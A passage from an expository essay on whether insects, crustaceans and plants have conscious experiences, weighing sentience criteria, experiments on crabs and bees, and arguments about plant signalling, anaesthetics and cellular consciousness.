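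Mallatt and Feinberg mostly supported the argument but thought parts of Merker's theory were controversial. They suggested that the cortex may have taken over functions that older structures performed in the ancestors of mammals. Humans might then need a cortex for experience even though insects and fish do not. This would answer Key's objection to insect consciousness, but it would also weaken the original argument. If the human midbrain can no longer support experience by itself, evidence from humans can't show that an insect's equivalent is enough.

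Birch describes the argument as an analogy that rests on a specific theory, so it can be no stronger than that theory. It can still matter to someone who doubts Merker. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that he is right, and a 90 per cent chance that insect brains meet his conditions if he is, they should put the chance that insects have experiences at 18 per cent or more, before considering any insect behaviour.

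### Nociception and pain

If you touch a hot pan, your hand pulls back before you feel any pain. Receptors called nociceptors detect the heat, and a circuit through the spinal cord moves the arm. This detection and response is called nociception. Pain is the unpleasant experience that usually follows. A spinal cord severed from the brain can still pull a leg away from a shock, so pulling away from something harmful is very little evidence that an animal feels pain.

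Klein and Barron point out that "pain" is ambiguous as well. They use it to mean a bodily sensation, like hunger or thirst, that helps an animal protect itself from injury, and they think it obvious that insects have pain in this sense. They argue that nobody would seriously doubt that a conscious animal can feel hungry, and that pain should be no different. This seems reasonable, but it depends on insects being conscious. Klein and Barron also distinguish pain from suffering. Some people with brain damage say that they feel pain but do not mind it, so even an insect that felt pain might not find it unpleasant.

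### The eight criteria

In 2021, a team led by Birch at the London School of Economics reviewed more than 300 studies for the British government. They asked whether there was good evidence of sentience in cephalopods, such as octopuses, and in decapods, such as crabs, lobsters and shrimps. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) sets out the team's framework, which focuses on pain and has eight criteria.

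| Criterion | What the animal must have or do |
|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | It has receptors for damaging stimuli. |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Parts of its brain combine information from different senses. |
| 3. Connections | Signals from its nociceptors reach those parts of the brain. |
| 4. Effects of painkillers | Anaesthetics, painkillers or similar chemicals made by its own body change how it responds to harm. |
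| 5. Trade-offs | It weighs a threat or injury against a possible reward. |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | It deals with an injury in ways that a simple reflex does not explain, such as tending the wound. |
| 7. Associative learning | It learns what predicts harm, which takes more than habituation or sensitisation. |
| 8. Wanting painkillers | When injured, it seeks out painkillers or places where it has received them. |

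The team rated its confidence that each group met each criterion. It counted high or very high confidence on at least seven criteria as very strong evidence of sentience, on five or six as strong evidence, and on three or four as substantial evidence. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* reports that true crabs, such as shore crabs, met five. Lobsters and crayfish met three, and so did the group that includes hermit crabs, which are not true crabs. Octopuses met seven.

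A low score often reflects a lack of research. *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood* reports no clear evidence that any decapod or cephalopod fails a criterion. Where a group did not meet one, researchers had not gathered enough evidence. True crabs have been studied far more than shrimps, so their higher scores do not show that they are more likely to feel pain.

However, in experiments by Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes, swamp crayfish and grass shrimp did not respond to extremely acidic or alkaline substances as if these were harmful. Comstock (2022) cites these results and suggests that Crump and colleagues should be less confident that a related family of shrimps has nociceptors. But Puri and Faulkes later found that crayfish do react to damaging heat, so an animal may have nociceptors for one kind of harm and not for another.

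In a 2022 review, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, including Birch and the bee researcher Lars Chittka, applied the same criteria to insects. Adult flies and cockroaches met six of them. The evidence for bees, butterflies and crickets was weaker. The reviewers again found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion.

Some of the criteria are stronger evidence of experience than others. The first three describe the path a signal takes, and a signal could do that without the animal feeling anything. Simple associative learning is possible in a spinal cord. Seeking painkillers seems to be better evidence, since an animal that only had reflexes would have no obvious reason to want relief. Robyn Crook reported in 2021 that octopuses injected with acid came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. A similar result in crabs would be stronger evidence than another study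 of how they pull away from harm.

A sceptic could accept that crabs meet several criteria for sentience and still suspend judgement. The abilities accompany sentience in humans, but humans may not need sentience for them. Masking experiments could help test this by keeping people from consciously perceiving a stimulus and checking whether they still show the abilities.

### Crabs and electric shocks

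Hermit crabs protect their soft abdomens by living in empty snail shells, and they prefer some kinds of shell to others. In 2009, Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks through wires inside their shells. Only shocked crabs came out, and they were more likely to leave a kind of shell they liked less. When the researchers offered a new shell to crabs that had stayed inside, those that had been shocked approached it sooner, inspected it for less time and were more likely to move in. Elwood and Barry Magee later found that shocked crabs were less likely to abandon their shells when the water smelled of a predator.

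The crabs' response depended on what they would lose by leaving, not just on whether the shock reached a fixed strength. A reflex that is harder to trigger when a crab has a good grip on a well-fitting shell could still explain some of this. Such a reflex less easily explains the crabs' interest in a new shell, because the shock had stopped by then.

Magee and Elwood also tested 90 shore crabs, which like to hide from light. In each of ten trials, they put each crab in a brightly lit tank with two dark shelters, one of which gave it shocks. Crabs shocked on the second trial were more likely to choose the other shelter on the third, and as the trials went on, more of those that entered the shock shelter walked back out into the light. Each shelter had a different pattern above it, but the crabs did not rely on the patterns. They had apparently learned which way to go, because when the researchers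 turned a crab to face a different way at the start, it went to the shock shelter.

This learning is faster and more flexible than anything a severed spinal cord has done, because the crabs gave up a shelter and darkness to avoid the shock. But learning to go left after being hurt on the right is fairly simple, and we don't know whether a person would have to feel the shock to learn it.

Ben Diggles, a fish health specialist and one of the main critics of this research, has argued that an electric shock imitates an injury poorly because it can set off nerves directly instead of acting through nociceptors. He has also argued that sentience researchers give too little weight to failed replications. The criticism of shocks is fair, and it makes experiments with heat or wounds more valuable, but it does not explain why a crab would put up with a shock in a good shell and not in a bad one.

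Crayfish can show something like anxiety. In 2014, Pascal Fossat and colleagues reported that crayfish avoided the brightly lit arms of a maze after a series of shocks, whereas unshocked crayfish explored them. A drug used to treat anxiety in humans restored the exploring. The shocks had put the crayfish into a state that continued after the shocks ended and affected their behaviour in a new place. It is harder to tell whether this state feels like anything to a crayfish, because the drug would probably act on its nerve cells and change its behaviour either way.

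### Hot feeders and rolling balls

In 2022, Gibbons, Chittka and colleagues tested whether bumblebees would put up with heat to get sweeter food. The bees could drink from unheated feeders or from feeders heated to 55°C, which is hot enough to harm them. The heated feeders always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. When the unheated feeders held the same solution, bees avoided the heated ones. As the researchers reduced the sugar in the unheated feeders to 30, 20 and then 10 per cent, bees went to the heated feeders more often. They recognised the feeders by colours they had learned, so their brains must have combined a memory of the sugar with a memory of the heat.

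A bee might do this by simple arithmetic, scoring each feeder by its percentage of sugar and subtracting 25 if the feeder is hot. A hot feeder with 40 per cent sugar would then score 15, which beats an unheated feeder with 10 per cent sugar but loses to one with 20. A robot could certainly do this sum, and Shelley Adamo, who studies insect behaviour and physiology, has asked what a robot would gain from feeling pain. Klein and Barron think that pain is useful precisely because it lets an animal weigh injury against its other needs. The experiment shows that bees do this weighing, but not whether the heat feels unpleasant to them.

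Work on pleasure raises the same problem. In a study of bumblebee play led by Samadi Galpayage Dona, also published in 2022, 45 bees could walk along a clear path to food or turn aside to an area with small wooden balls. Individual bees turned aside and rolled balls between 1 and 117 times, without any reward. Young bees rolled more balls than older ones, as one might expect if the rolling was play.

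In a second experiment, 42 other bees had access to two chambers of different colours, one with balls and one without. When the researchers later removed the balls, the bees preferred the colour of the chamber that had contained them, so the balls must have been rewarding in some way and the bees weren't just bumping into them. Bees may enjoy rolling balls, or young bees may have an urge to handle objects that gives them practice for working with flowers but involves no enjoyment.

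In 2016, Clint Perry, Luigi Baciadonna and Chittka also tested bumblebees for something like optimism. They trained the bees to expect sugar at one colour and water at another, then showed them a colour in between. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to the ambiguous colour faster. They also recovered more quickly from a simulated spider attack, and a drug that blocks dopamine removed these effects. People in a good mood tend to interpret ambiguous things more favourably, so the researchers described the bees as being in an emotion-like state.

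The sugar might just have made the bees more active. *Shared feelings?* describes a later test that avoids this problem, with 48 bees in each group. Bees found, for example, a strong sugar solution on the right in a maze of one colour and a weaker one on the left in a maze of another colour. When the maze was a colour in between, bees that had received an unexpected reward tended to turn towards the side that had held the stronger solution, which extra energy does not explain. Bees that had only met a rewarded bee also became more optimistic, and the researchers used transparent partitions to test whether seeing the other bee was enough.

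Learning could also explain the bees' optimism. A bee that has just found sugar, or seen another bee that has, may have learned that food is plentiful, which would give it reason to expect more, whatever its mood. A person can likewise be optimistic about the weather because of the forecast, without feeling cheerful.

### Bumblebees that seem to lick their lips

In July 2026, Yonghe Zhou, Fei Peng, Barron and colleagues published a study of how bumblebees move their mouthparts after tasting different liquids. Smithsonian magazine's *Bumblebees Seem to ‘Lick Their Lips’ After Sweet Treats* reports that the researchers offered droplets of plain, sweet, salty and bitter water to bees from 18 colonies and filmed them in slow motion. After tasting sugar, bees kept extending and retracting their tongues even when the droplet was gone. After tasting salty or bitter water, they shook their heads,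 wiped their mouths and backed away.

Human babies and baby rats both lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has used these expressions to separate "liking" from "wanting" in rats. A smoker, for instance, may badly want a cigarette but not enjoy it. Berridge found that different systems in a rat's brain control liking and wanting.

Zhou and colleagues first checked whether a bee's tongue movements were a fixed reaction to sugar. They dehydrated some bees by briefly warming them to 40°C. These bees drank weak salt water eagerly and then made the movements that bees normally make after sugar (Barron, 2026, *Bees ‘facial expressions’ may be a sign of their inner lives*). The response to the same taste could therefore change with what the bee needed.

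The researchers then tried to separate liking from wanting. According to Asian Scientist's *Bumblebees Make ‘Yum’ And ‘Eww’ Faces, Study Finds* (2026), they gave bees sugar mixed with salt, fed bees that were nearly full, or offered a weak solution just after a strong one. The bees almost always drank but rarely made the tongue movements afterwards. Giving bees dopamine or octopamine made them keener to feed without increasing the movements. Anandamide, a chemical related to pleasure in mammals, increased the movements but didn't make the bees keener to feed.

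This is some of the best evidence so far that insects evaluate things in more than one way. It is also a better candidate for a sign of pleasure than ball-rolling, because bees could want to roll balls without liking it. An important weakness is that reactions to taste may not require pleasure. In the 1970s, Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren found that rats still licked and gaped at tastes after surgeons had disconnected the brainstem from the rest of the brain, and few people think a brainstem alone can enjoy sugar. The effects of thirst and fullness in bees are harder to dismiss, but the state of the body can adjust a reflex as well as a feeling.

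Barron says that the responses reveal the bee's "subjective inner physiological state", but that the study does not show conclusively that a bee feels liking or disliking. The word "subjective" could mislead, because it might mean only that the response depends on the individual bee's state, which the experiment with dehydrated bees showed, or it might mean that the bee feels something. Barron also told New Scientist that the bee is "experiencing its world", which goes beyond the results.

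### The best case for doubt

Sceptics can point to insects that do not protect themselves when injured. In a 1984 paper, Craig Eisemann and colleagues listed insects that kept walking on a crushed foot as firmly as before, and locusts that kept eating while a mantis ate them. An injured dog limps, and would be unlikely to keep eating while another animal attacked it. If pain exists to protect the body, and these insects did nothing to protect theirs, perhaps they were not in pain.

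But Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2024 that bumblebees touched on one antenna with a hot probe groomed that antenna more than the other. People sometimes feel nothing from a serious wound until a battle or a match is over, so an animal that ignores one injury might still feel others. The locusts' behavior is still evidence against the view that insects feel pain much as we do. An insect might find heat unpleasant but feel nothing when its foot is crushed.

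Adamo bases her doubts on how insect brains are organised. In humans, pain involves a network that connects nociception with memory, emotion and thought. Insects process nociceptive signals mainly in two areas, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, and there is little evidence that a network connects these areas to produce pain. Adamo accepts that a simpler circuit might produce a modest form of pain. But neurons use a lot of a small animal's resources, and she doubts that pain would have evolved if circuits that needed fewer resources could produce the same behaviour.

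However, pain might not require extra neurons. If Klein and Barron are right, insects already need a system that weighs their needs against each other, and feeling might come with that system without any extra neurons. The lack of a coordinated pain network would also be stronger evidence against insect pain if insects had to feel pain the way humans do. Even so, Adamo's argument is a reason not to treat each clever behaviour as another sign of pain, since one small circuit might explain many of them.

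Klein and Barron doubt that any behavioural test could separate animals with experiences from those without unless researchers also knew how the brain produced the behaviour. *Phenomenal interface theory* makes a related criticism of the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which recognises a realistic possibility of consciousness in insects and decapods. The declaration relies heavily on a list of markers, and without a theory such a list doesn't explain how or why these animals would be conscious.

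### What would be left to argue about

Some of these disputes would disappear if everyone used words the same way. Klein and Barron's remark that insects obviously feel pain seems to contradict Adamo directly, but she could agree with them if "pain" meant only nociception. If it meant an unpleasant experience, they would have to defend the claim that insects have experiences, and their remark would no longer seem obvious. Similarly, someone who says that bees are unconscious because they can't reflect on their own minds may not be disagreeing with Klein and Barron, who don't claim that bees can.

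Key and Merker both use "consciousness" to mean phenomenal consciousness, but they disagree about whether the midbrain is enough to produce it in humans, so sharing a definition doesn't settle the question. Better evidence about people could change their minds, and would also affect how likely it seems that insects have experiences.

Two people could also accept the midbrain argument and still disagree about whether insects feel pain. The argument concerns experience of any kind, while the eight criteria concern experiences that feel bad. Suppose Klein and Barron are right, and an insect walking on a crushed foot sees the ground in front of it. The insect would be phenomenally conscious, but we would still have to find out whether its foot hurts.

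Elwood and Adamo would still disagree about trade-offs even if they agreed that the question is whether a crab leaving its shell feels something unpleasant, because they disagree about how often an animal that felt nothing would behave that way. Researchers could study this in people by pairing a reward with heat too faint or too brief to notice. If people weighed the heat against the reward without feeling it, the crab's choice would be much weaker evidence of pain.

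## Are plants conscious?

Plants detect light, gravity, touch and injury, and they change how they grow in response. If being conscious means only that, plants are conscious. The dispute is about whether it feels like anything to be a plant. Nobody has yet produced good evidence that it does, and several well-known arguments for plant consciousness rely on inferring experience from detection without explaining why the inference holds.

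### From Fechner to plant neurobiology

In the eighteenth century, the physiologist Albrecht von Haller distinguished irritability, which is reaction without feeling, from sensation, which he located in the nerves. On his account, a *Mimosa* leaf could fold at a touch without feeling anything. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) shows how this contrast shaped later debates. In 1793, for example, Alexander von Humboldt asked whether plants might feel even without nerves, and concluded there was no sure way to tell.

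Fechner argued in his 1848 book *Nanna* that plants feel. When people objected that plants have no nerves, he replied that a violin needs strings to make music but a flute doesn't. *G. T. Fechner (1848)* recounts his story of a toothwort that fell down a mine and grew a stem 20 metres long towards the light. The plant normally grows 20 to 30 centimetres tall. Fechner saw this as the work of an inner drive, although a plant that simply kept growing until it reached light would do the same. Psychologists of the time found the book too spiritual, and botanists called it unscientific. Fechner admitted that the evidence was insufficient, but he preferred a world full of feeling to a "dark and cold" one.

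Charles Darwin and his son Francis made a more cautious comparison in 1880. They had found that pressing, burning or cutting one side of a root's tip makes the part above it bend away. They wrote that the tip acts "like the brain of one of the lower animals" because it receives impressions and directs movements. But they pointed out that plants have no nerves, and Charles Darwin thought that the origin of mental powers was a problem for the distant future. They were comparing how the root controls its growth, and left open whether the root feels anything.

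The subject became disreputable after 1973, when Peter Tompkins and Christopher Bird published *The Secret Life of Plants*, a bestseller in which they claimed that plants can read minds and enjoy Beethoven. In 2005, a group of botanists tried to make it respectable again under the name "plant neurobiology". Two years later, 36 plant scientists replied that using the term "neurobiology" for organisms without nerves would only cause confusion. The group eventually replaced "neurobiology" with "signaling and behavior". Two of its supporters, Baluška and Yokawa, insist in *Anaesthetics and plants* (2021) that nobody had ever claimed that plants have real neurons.

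Some plant neurobiologists revived Charles and Francis Darwin's comparison of the root tip to a brain and placed a "brain-like command center" there. Lincoln Taiz and colleagues objected that cells regulate one another throughout a plant, so the whole plant could be called a brain, but the word would then be meaningless.

### How the answer depends on the definition

The plant biologist Trewavas (2021), in *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems*, suggests keeping the word "consciousness" for humans and using "awareness" for all other organisms. He points out that we can ask only humans what they experience. According to a dictionary of psychology he cites, it is "only necessary to be aware of the outside world" to be conscious. Trewavas counts an organism as aware if it detects a change, assesses it and adjusts its behaviour. A plant does all three when it grows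 a longer stem in response to shade from its neighbours.

Trewavas says that this change of word avoids a "sterile argument", but he doesn't leave it there. His reasoning continues roughly as follows:

1. Plants are aware of their surroundings.
2. To be aware of one's surroundings is to be conscious.
3. Therefore, plants are conscious.

This argument has the same gap as the one about the bee that knows where the flowers are. The shaded plant is aware in the sense that it detects and responds to its surroundings, so the argument shows only that it is conscious in that sense. Bacteria are also conscious in that sense, as Trewavas accepts.

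Mallatt and colleagues, the best-known critics of plant consciousness, accept nearly the same definition as its proponents. They quote a paper by Trewavas and others that describes consciousness as the capacity to be aware of the environment and to integrate sensory information for purposeful behaviour. They agree, as long as "aware" means having a felt experience and "purposeful" means that the organism intends what it does, not just that natural selection has made the behaviour useful. In *Intelligence without neurons*, an editorial in the journal that published both sides, Nick (2021) suggests that ambiguous terms have contributed a great deal to the controversy.

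Trewavas's second argument uses integrated information theory, according to which how conscious a system is depends on how much information it has as a whole beyond what its parts have separately. This quantity is called Φ (phi), and the theory does not require a conscious system to have neurons. Trewavas thinks a plant integrates information in its meristems, the regions at the tips of roots and shoots where cells divide. If you cut a root's meristem in half lengthwise, neither half works until it regenerates, and then the plant has two root tips instead of one. He says we should expect this of something that integrates information.

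But a heart cut in half also stops working, and few people think a heart has experiences. Researchers can't yet calculate Φ for a meristem because, as Trewavas acknowledges, they still have to identify the states it can be in. The argument also depends on a disputed theory. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that a mature plant contains many conscious meristems, and the plant as a whole might still have no experiences.

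The philosopher Paco Calvo writes explicitly about experience. In a 2017 paper, he asked Nagel's question about plants. Mallatt and colleagues report his view that there could be something it is like to be a plant, even though plants have no neurons. In a later book, Calvo and Natalie Lawrence suggested that plants might have subjective experiences quite unlike human emotions or animal pain. These experiences would arise as the plant predicts what will happen and adapts when it is wrong. Arthur Reber and František Baluška go further and hold that every living cell is conscious.

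Other defenders of plant abilities make no claim about experience. In *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, the philosopher Claudia Rosciglione says that plants may have a minimal kind of cognition. To have it, a plant must combine several signals depending on context, select flexibly among responses, use information from beyond the present stimulus, and adjust as a whole organism in ways that a simple link between stimulus and response can't explain. Some plants flower only after a cold winter, so they retain information about the cold, but Rosciglione doesn't count this alone as cognition. Roots that search for nutrients are a better candidate, if they select among responses. Even a plant that met every condition might feel nothing, and Rosciglione finds no sufficient evidence that any plant has experiences.

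In *Plant emotion revisited*, Forsman and Jussila (2026) argue that plants could have emotions they do not feel. They start from "core affect", a bodily state that people experience as pleasant or unpleasant, and as calm or excited. They propose that plants have a system with a similar role, *emotus plantarum*, which would use electrical and chemical signals to coordinate a plant's responses to heat, injury and other stresses. They say that because plants have no brain, they do not "feel" or "experience" anything.

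Some human emotional processes are unconscious, so an unfelt emotion is conceivable. But a plant's stress hormones and electrical signals already have names, and it is unclear what calling them an emotion system adds. Rosciglione makes a similar point about "root brains" and "plant synapses". If such a term leads to no new predictions, the established terms are better. Calling the system emotional may also lead readers to think that plants have feelings, which Forsman and Jussila deny.

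In *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, Damasio and Damasio (2024) distinguish sensing from feeling. They think that plants and single cells sense and respond covertly, without feeling, and that feelings arise only in organisms with nervous systems. On their view, a leaf can detect a caterpillar's bite without feeling pain.

### The case against plant experience

Mallatt and colleagues complain that defenders of plant consciousness often use the same evidence for intelligence and for consciousness. Their own paper sets intelligence aside and examines 12 claims about phenomenal consciousness.

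Several of the claims are about electrical signals. Plants produce action potentials, brief electrical pulses that travel from cell to cell, often in response to touch, cold or light. Burned or wounded plants also produce slower changes in voltage called variation potentials. Mallatt and colleagues regard these as the closest thing plants have to the nerve signals that lead to pain. The table shows how long each signal would take to travel 10 centimetres at the speeds they report.

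| Signal | Speed in metres per second | Time to travel 10 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Action potentials in animals | 0.5 to 100 | 0.2 to 0.001 seconds |
| Slow signals from wounds in humans | 0.5 to 2 | 0.2 to 0.05 seconds |
| Action potentials in plants | 0.04 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 0.17 seconds |
| Variation potentials in plants | About 0.001 | About 100 seconds |

The two sides largely agree on signal speeds. Trewavas cites Jagadis Bose, an early twentieth-century physicist who believed that plants have a nervous system and who measured speeds of 12 to 40 centimetres per second. This is within the range that Mallatt and colleagues give for action potentials in plants.

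If plants had experiences, these might unfold slowly, so slow signals don't rule out consciousness. A more serious problem is how little information a variation potential can convey. A neuron can indicate how strong a stimulus is by how rapidly it fires, but a plant can produce at most one variation potential every ten minutes, and each one fades as it spreads. Mallatt and colleagues conclude that variation potentials could not carry the kind of code that consciousness depends on in animals.

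They also argue that a plant's action potentials mainly control water. During each one, potassium and chloride flow out of the cell, which changes how much water the cell holds. Action potentials in animals don't change this balance. But a signal can both move water and carry information. *Potassium extrusion by plant cells* describes how touching *Mimosa* sets off action potentials, after which water shifts within the joints and the leaflets drop. The joints are responding to something that happened elsewhere in the plant, but this gives us no reason to think that the plant felt the touch.

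A stronger argument against plant consciousness is that plants seem to lack feedback. Many scientists think that experience depends on signals passing back and forth in the brain. Mallatt and colleagues say that researchers have recorded electrical signals going out through a plant but never any coming back in reply. Roots and shoots of plants in the bean family do influence each other when the roots form nodules for bacteria, but mostly by sending small proteins through the sap. Trewavas suggests that waves of calcium passing in and out of cells in a meristem could work like the brain's feedback, but nobody has shown that they do. Mallatt and colleagues also point out that scientists understand electrical signalling much less well in plants than in animals, so a future experiment might find feedback.

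Calvo and others have suggested that the phloem, the tissue that carries sugar around a plant, forms a network that could work like a simple brain. But the phloem consists mostly of long, unbranched strands with some links between them, whereas an average human neuron connects with about 10,000 others. Young seedlings don't have these links between strands, yet they turn towards light and make many other movements that people cite as signs of consciousness. So either those movements don't require consciousness or the network doesn't produce it.

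The supposed command centre is also in an unlikely place for a brain, a zone of immature cells just behind the root tip. As a maize root grows, all the cells in this zone move out of it about every 4.7 hours, and new ones replace them. Mallatt and colleagues think that no stable network could form there. This would make it hard for the zone to store memories for days, but it is less clear that it rules out experience, since a pain that lasts a second doesn't need the same cells to stay in place for days. Some defenders of plant consciousness reject the idea of a command centre and say that consciousness arises from the plant as a whole.

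Finally, Mallatt and colleagues deny that plants anticipate anything. A root growing towards water follows a trail of moisture, and a vine sweeps its tip around until it hits a support. They compare this to how the roundworm *C. elegans* finds distant food, by tracking smells and searching methodically when it loses the trail. The spiders that planned a detour could no longer see or smell their prey when they chose a path. No experiment has removed the trail and shown that a plant can still find its goal.

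This is a fair reply to people who say that plants must be conscious because they plan ahead. But Mallatt and colleagues call what the spiders do "proactive, conscious behavior", and nobody has shown that the spiders needed conscious experience to find their prey. If a plant can't plan a detour, it lacks one possible marker of experience. This makes it only slightly less likely to have experiences, because an organism that never goes anywhere has little use for planning detours, whether or not it feels anything.

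### Do these criteria assume an animal model?

Defenders of plant consciousness answer all of these points by arguing that neurons, fast signals, feedback and detours are what we find in animals, so it is hardly surprising that plants don't have them. When Taiz and colleagues objected that talk of plants learning and feeling treats them as if they were human, Calvo and Trewavas replied, "This is surely circular reasoning". *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond* similarly recommends adjusting our expectations to the system we are studying, since different physical structures might support experience.

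The reply is right that the absence of neurons does not prove the absence of experience, since things other than brains might support it too. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith similarly argues that an animal without the brain processes that go with experience in humans might still have experience of a different kind.

But the reply gives no reason to think that plants have experiences. In Fechner's comparison, we know that flutes make music without strings because we can hear them. If we had never heard a flute, we could not tell from its shape alone that it made music. We cannot directly observe any experiences a plant might have, so the only way to find out whether it has them is to look for something in the plant that accompanies experience in other organisms.

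The case for plant consciousness depends on comparing plants with animals. Calvo and Trewavas cite learning, memory and decisions in plants because these seem to indicate a mind in humans. If they count such similarities as evidence, they can't dismiss every difference as prejudice.

Some criteria for consciousness depend more on the animal model than others. Requiring signals to travel at a metre per second would be arbitrary. Requiring feedback is less arbitrary, because recurrent processing theory explains how feedback could matter, and the theory does not obviously require it to be fast or pass through neurons. Defenders of plant consciousness could accept this criterion and look for electrical feedback in plants. Nick observes that reviews on this subject vastly outnumber research papers, and he would like experiments that distinguish a complicated reaction from a real appraisal of the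 situation.

Godfrey-Smith raises a different doubt. Even if we set aside the question of neurons, it is hard to say what in a plant would have the experiences. He thinks of a plant as partly an individual and partly a community of stems and shoots that send signals to one another. This is less of a problem for a young seedling with one shoot and one root than for an old oak.

### Can you anaesthetise a plant?

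After a while under ether, a *Mimosa* plant stops folding its leaves when touched. Once the ether clears, touch makes them fold again. According to *Touch, light, wounding*, the physiologist Claude Bernard observed this in the nineteenth century, when Darwin was also trying chloroform and ether on carnivorous plants.

Yokawa, Kagenishi and colleagues (2018), in *Anaesthetics stop diverse plant organ movements*, tested several anaesthetics with quite different molecular structures. The Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior's *Anaesthetics have the same effects on plants as they have on animals* (2017) summarises the results. When the researchers touched the trigger hairs of anaesthetised Venus flytraps, the plants produced no electrical signal and the traps stayed open. Pea tendrils, which normally sweep around in search of a support, stopped moving and stayed curled up. Andrej Pavlovič,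 one of the researchers, says in Palacký University Olomouc's *Plants react to anaesthetics* that the plants in effect "stop perceiving their environment" until the anaesthetic wears off.

Some writers regard these effects as a sign that plants are conscious:

1. Anaesthetics stop plants from responding.
2. Anaesthetics take away consciousness in humans.
3. Therefore, plants have a consciousness for anaesthetics to take away.

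Baluška and Yokawa are more cautious, writing that humans lose awareness under anaesthesia and that the same "could also be hypothesised" for plants.

The argument is persuasive partly because "anaesthetise" has two meanings. *Diethyl ether anesthesia induces transient cytosolic [Ca2+] increase, heat shock proteins* explains that doctors usually define general anaesthetics as drugs that make people reversibly unconscious. Because the same drugs affect plants and single cells, researchers have proposed a broader definition, under which an anaesthetic disconnects an organism from its surroundings so that it neither senses nor responds. The flytraps were anaesthetised in this broader sense, but we could say they were anaesthetised in the doctors' sense only if we already knew they had been conscious.

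"Unconscious" is ambiguous in the same way. A flytrap under ether stops responding, so one could say that it has lost something like wakefulness. A patient under general anaesthesia has lost wakefulness too, but has normally also stopped having experiences and, unlike the flytrap, can tell us so afterwards.

Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, explain why the same drug can affect humans and plants differently. Anaesthetics act on parts that nearly all cells have, such as the membrane and the channels that let charged particles through it. In a human brain, this disrupts coordination between areas, and the person loses consciousness. A plant has no such coordinated activity, and its cells stop doing some of the things that depend on those membranes and channels. Draguhn and colleagues add that if a plant reacted chemically to an antidepressant, we would not conclude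 that it had been depressed.

Touching a flytrap's hairs normally sets off action potentials, which make the trap close. *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana* reports that anaesthetics block the electrical and calcium signals behind such fast movements. Without these signals, the trap would stay open whether or not the plant had any experiences, so its failure to close under anaesthesia is not evidence for or against plant consciousness.

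A drug that stops a plant's movements doesn't necessarily remove consciousness in people. Dentists use lidocaine to numb gums, and it leaves patients fully conscious, but *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* reports that it stops *Mimosa* from folding its leaves. In animals, lidocaine works by blocking a type of sodium channel that plants don't have, so it must act on *Mimosa* in some other way. It has no effect on Venus flytraps.

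If losing a function under ether showed that an organism was conscious, watercress seeds and brewer's yeast would be conscious too, which is more than most people who use this argument want to prove. *Sending Plants to Sleep*, a report from 1877, describes how ether stopped the seeds from germinating and made the yeast dormant, and how both recovered afterwards.

Baluška and Yokawa answer that even if anaesthetics affect many parts of a cell, plants can still help us find out how the drugs work. That may be true, and it would be useful to test new anaesthetics on peas before giving them to people. But being useful for drug tests is not evidence that plants lose consciousness under anaesthetics, since researchers can also test a painkiller on cells in a dish without the cells having to feel pain.

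Baluška has also pointed out that plants make substances that anaesthetise people, particularly when the plants are under stress. One is ethylene, which surgeons used in the early twentieth century. Perhaps plants produce it to relieve their own pain. Draguhn and colleagues think this idea may deserve further study, but note that plants make ethylene throughout their lives and use it as a hormone to control growth and ageing. Ripe fruit contains plenty of it, and we have no reason to think that ripening is painful.

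Pavlovič and colleagues anaesthetised Venus flytraps with ether and found that it also suppressed the build-up of jasmonates, hormones that help plants defend themselves after an injury. Botany One's *Anaesthetic blocks trap closure and wounding response in Venus flytraps* quotes their paper: "We do not claim that plants feel pain".

Anaesthesia could provide somewhat better evidence if plants lost coordination in the way that brains do. If, at a low dose of ether, each part of a plant still reacted to touch and sent out electrical signals but the parts no longer influenced one another, the effect would be closer to what happens in an anaesthetised person. This would suggest that plants have a kind of coordination that some theories connect with experience, though it would not show that the plant had experiences.

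### Is every cell conscious?

Reber and Baluška have a more radical reason to think that plants are conscious. Their theory, the cellular basis of consciousness, is that all awareness, sentience and consciousness comes from processes found in cells generally (Baluška, Miller and Reber, 2021, *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*). On this theory, plants don't need neurons to be conscious, because being a living cell is enough.

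*The CBC theory and its entailments* states that all species descend from the same ancient single-celled organisms. Supporters of the theory argue that if those organisms were sentient, so is everything that evolved from them. But evolution often removes traits, as it removed the legs of snakes, so plants might not be sentient even if the first cells were. The argument also assumes that the first cells were sentient, which is the claim that most needs support.

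The evidence that cells are conscious is mostly that they sense, respond, adapt and perhaps learn. *Cell consciousness* replies that when plants do such things, they are carrying out genetically programmed responses that we can explain without psychology. This does not rule out feeling, because natural selection has presumably shaped human pain too, and people still feel it. A better reply is that cells can do these things by simple chemistry, as the amoebas in mazes do. Such behaviour is evidence of feeling only if it is more common in cells that feel than in cells that don't.

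Mallatt and colleagues think the theory that every living cell is conscious leads to an absurd conclusion about people, because it implies that each of the trillions of cells in a human body is conscious. Yet a person who loses a leg loses an enormous number of cells without becoming any less conscious, whereas damage to far fewer brain cells can cause a coma.

This objection does not quite refute the theory, because the leg's cells might have had tiny experiences that the person never shared and so would not notice losing. But *The CBC theory and its entailments* says that a human mind is an aggregate of the consciousness of individual cells. If all the body's cells contribute, losing a leg should diminish the mind. If only brain cells contribute, then a cell must belong to the right kind of network to help make up a mind, and a plant may have no such network.

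To explain why the brain is special, Reber suggests that when nervous systems evolved, other cells "turned over" some of their consciousness to the nervous system and kept some for themselves. He admits that this is speculative, and Mallatt and colleagues doubt that anyone could test it. A skin cell that had given up most of its consciousness would presumably behave like one that never had any, so it is hard to see how an experiment could tell them apart.

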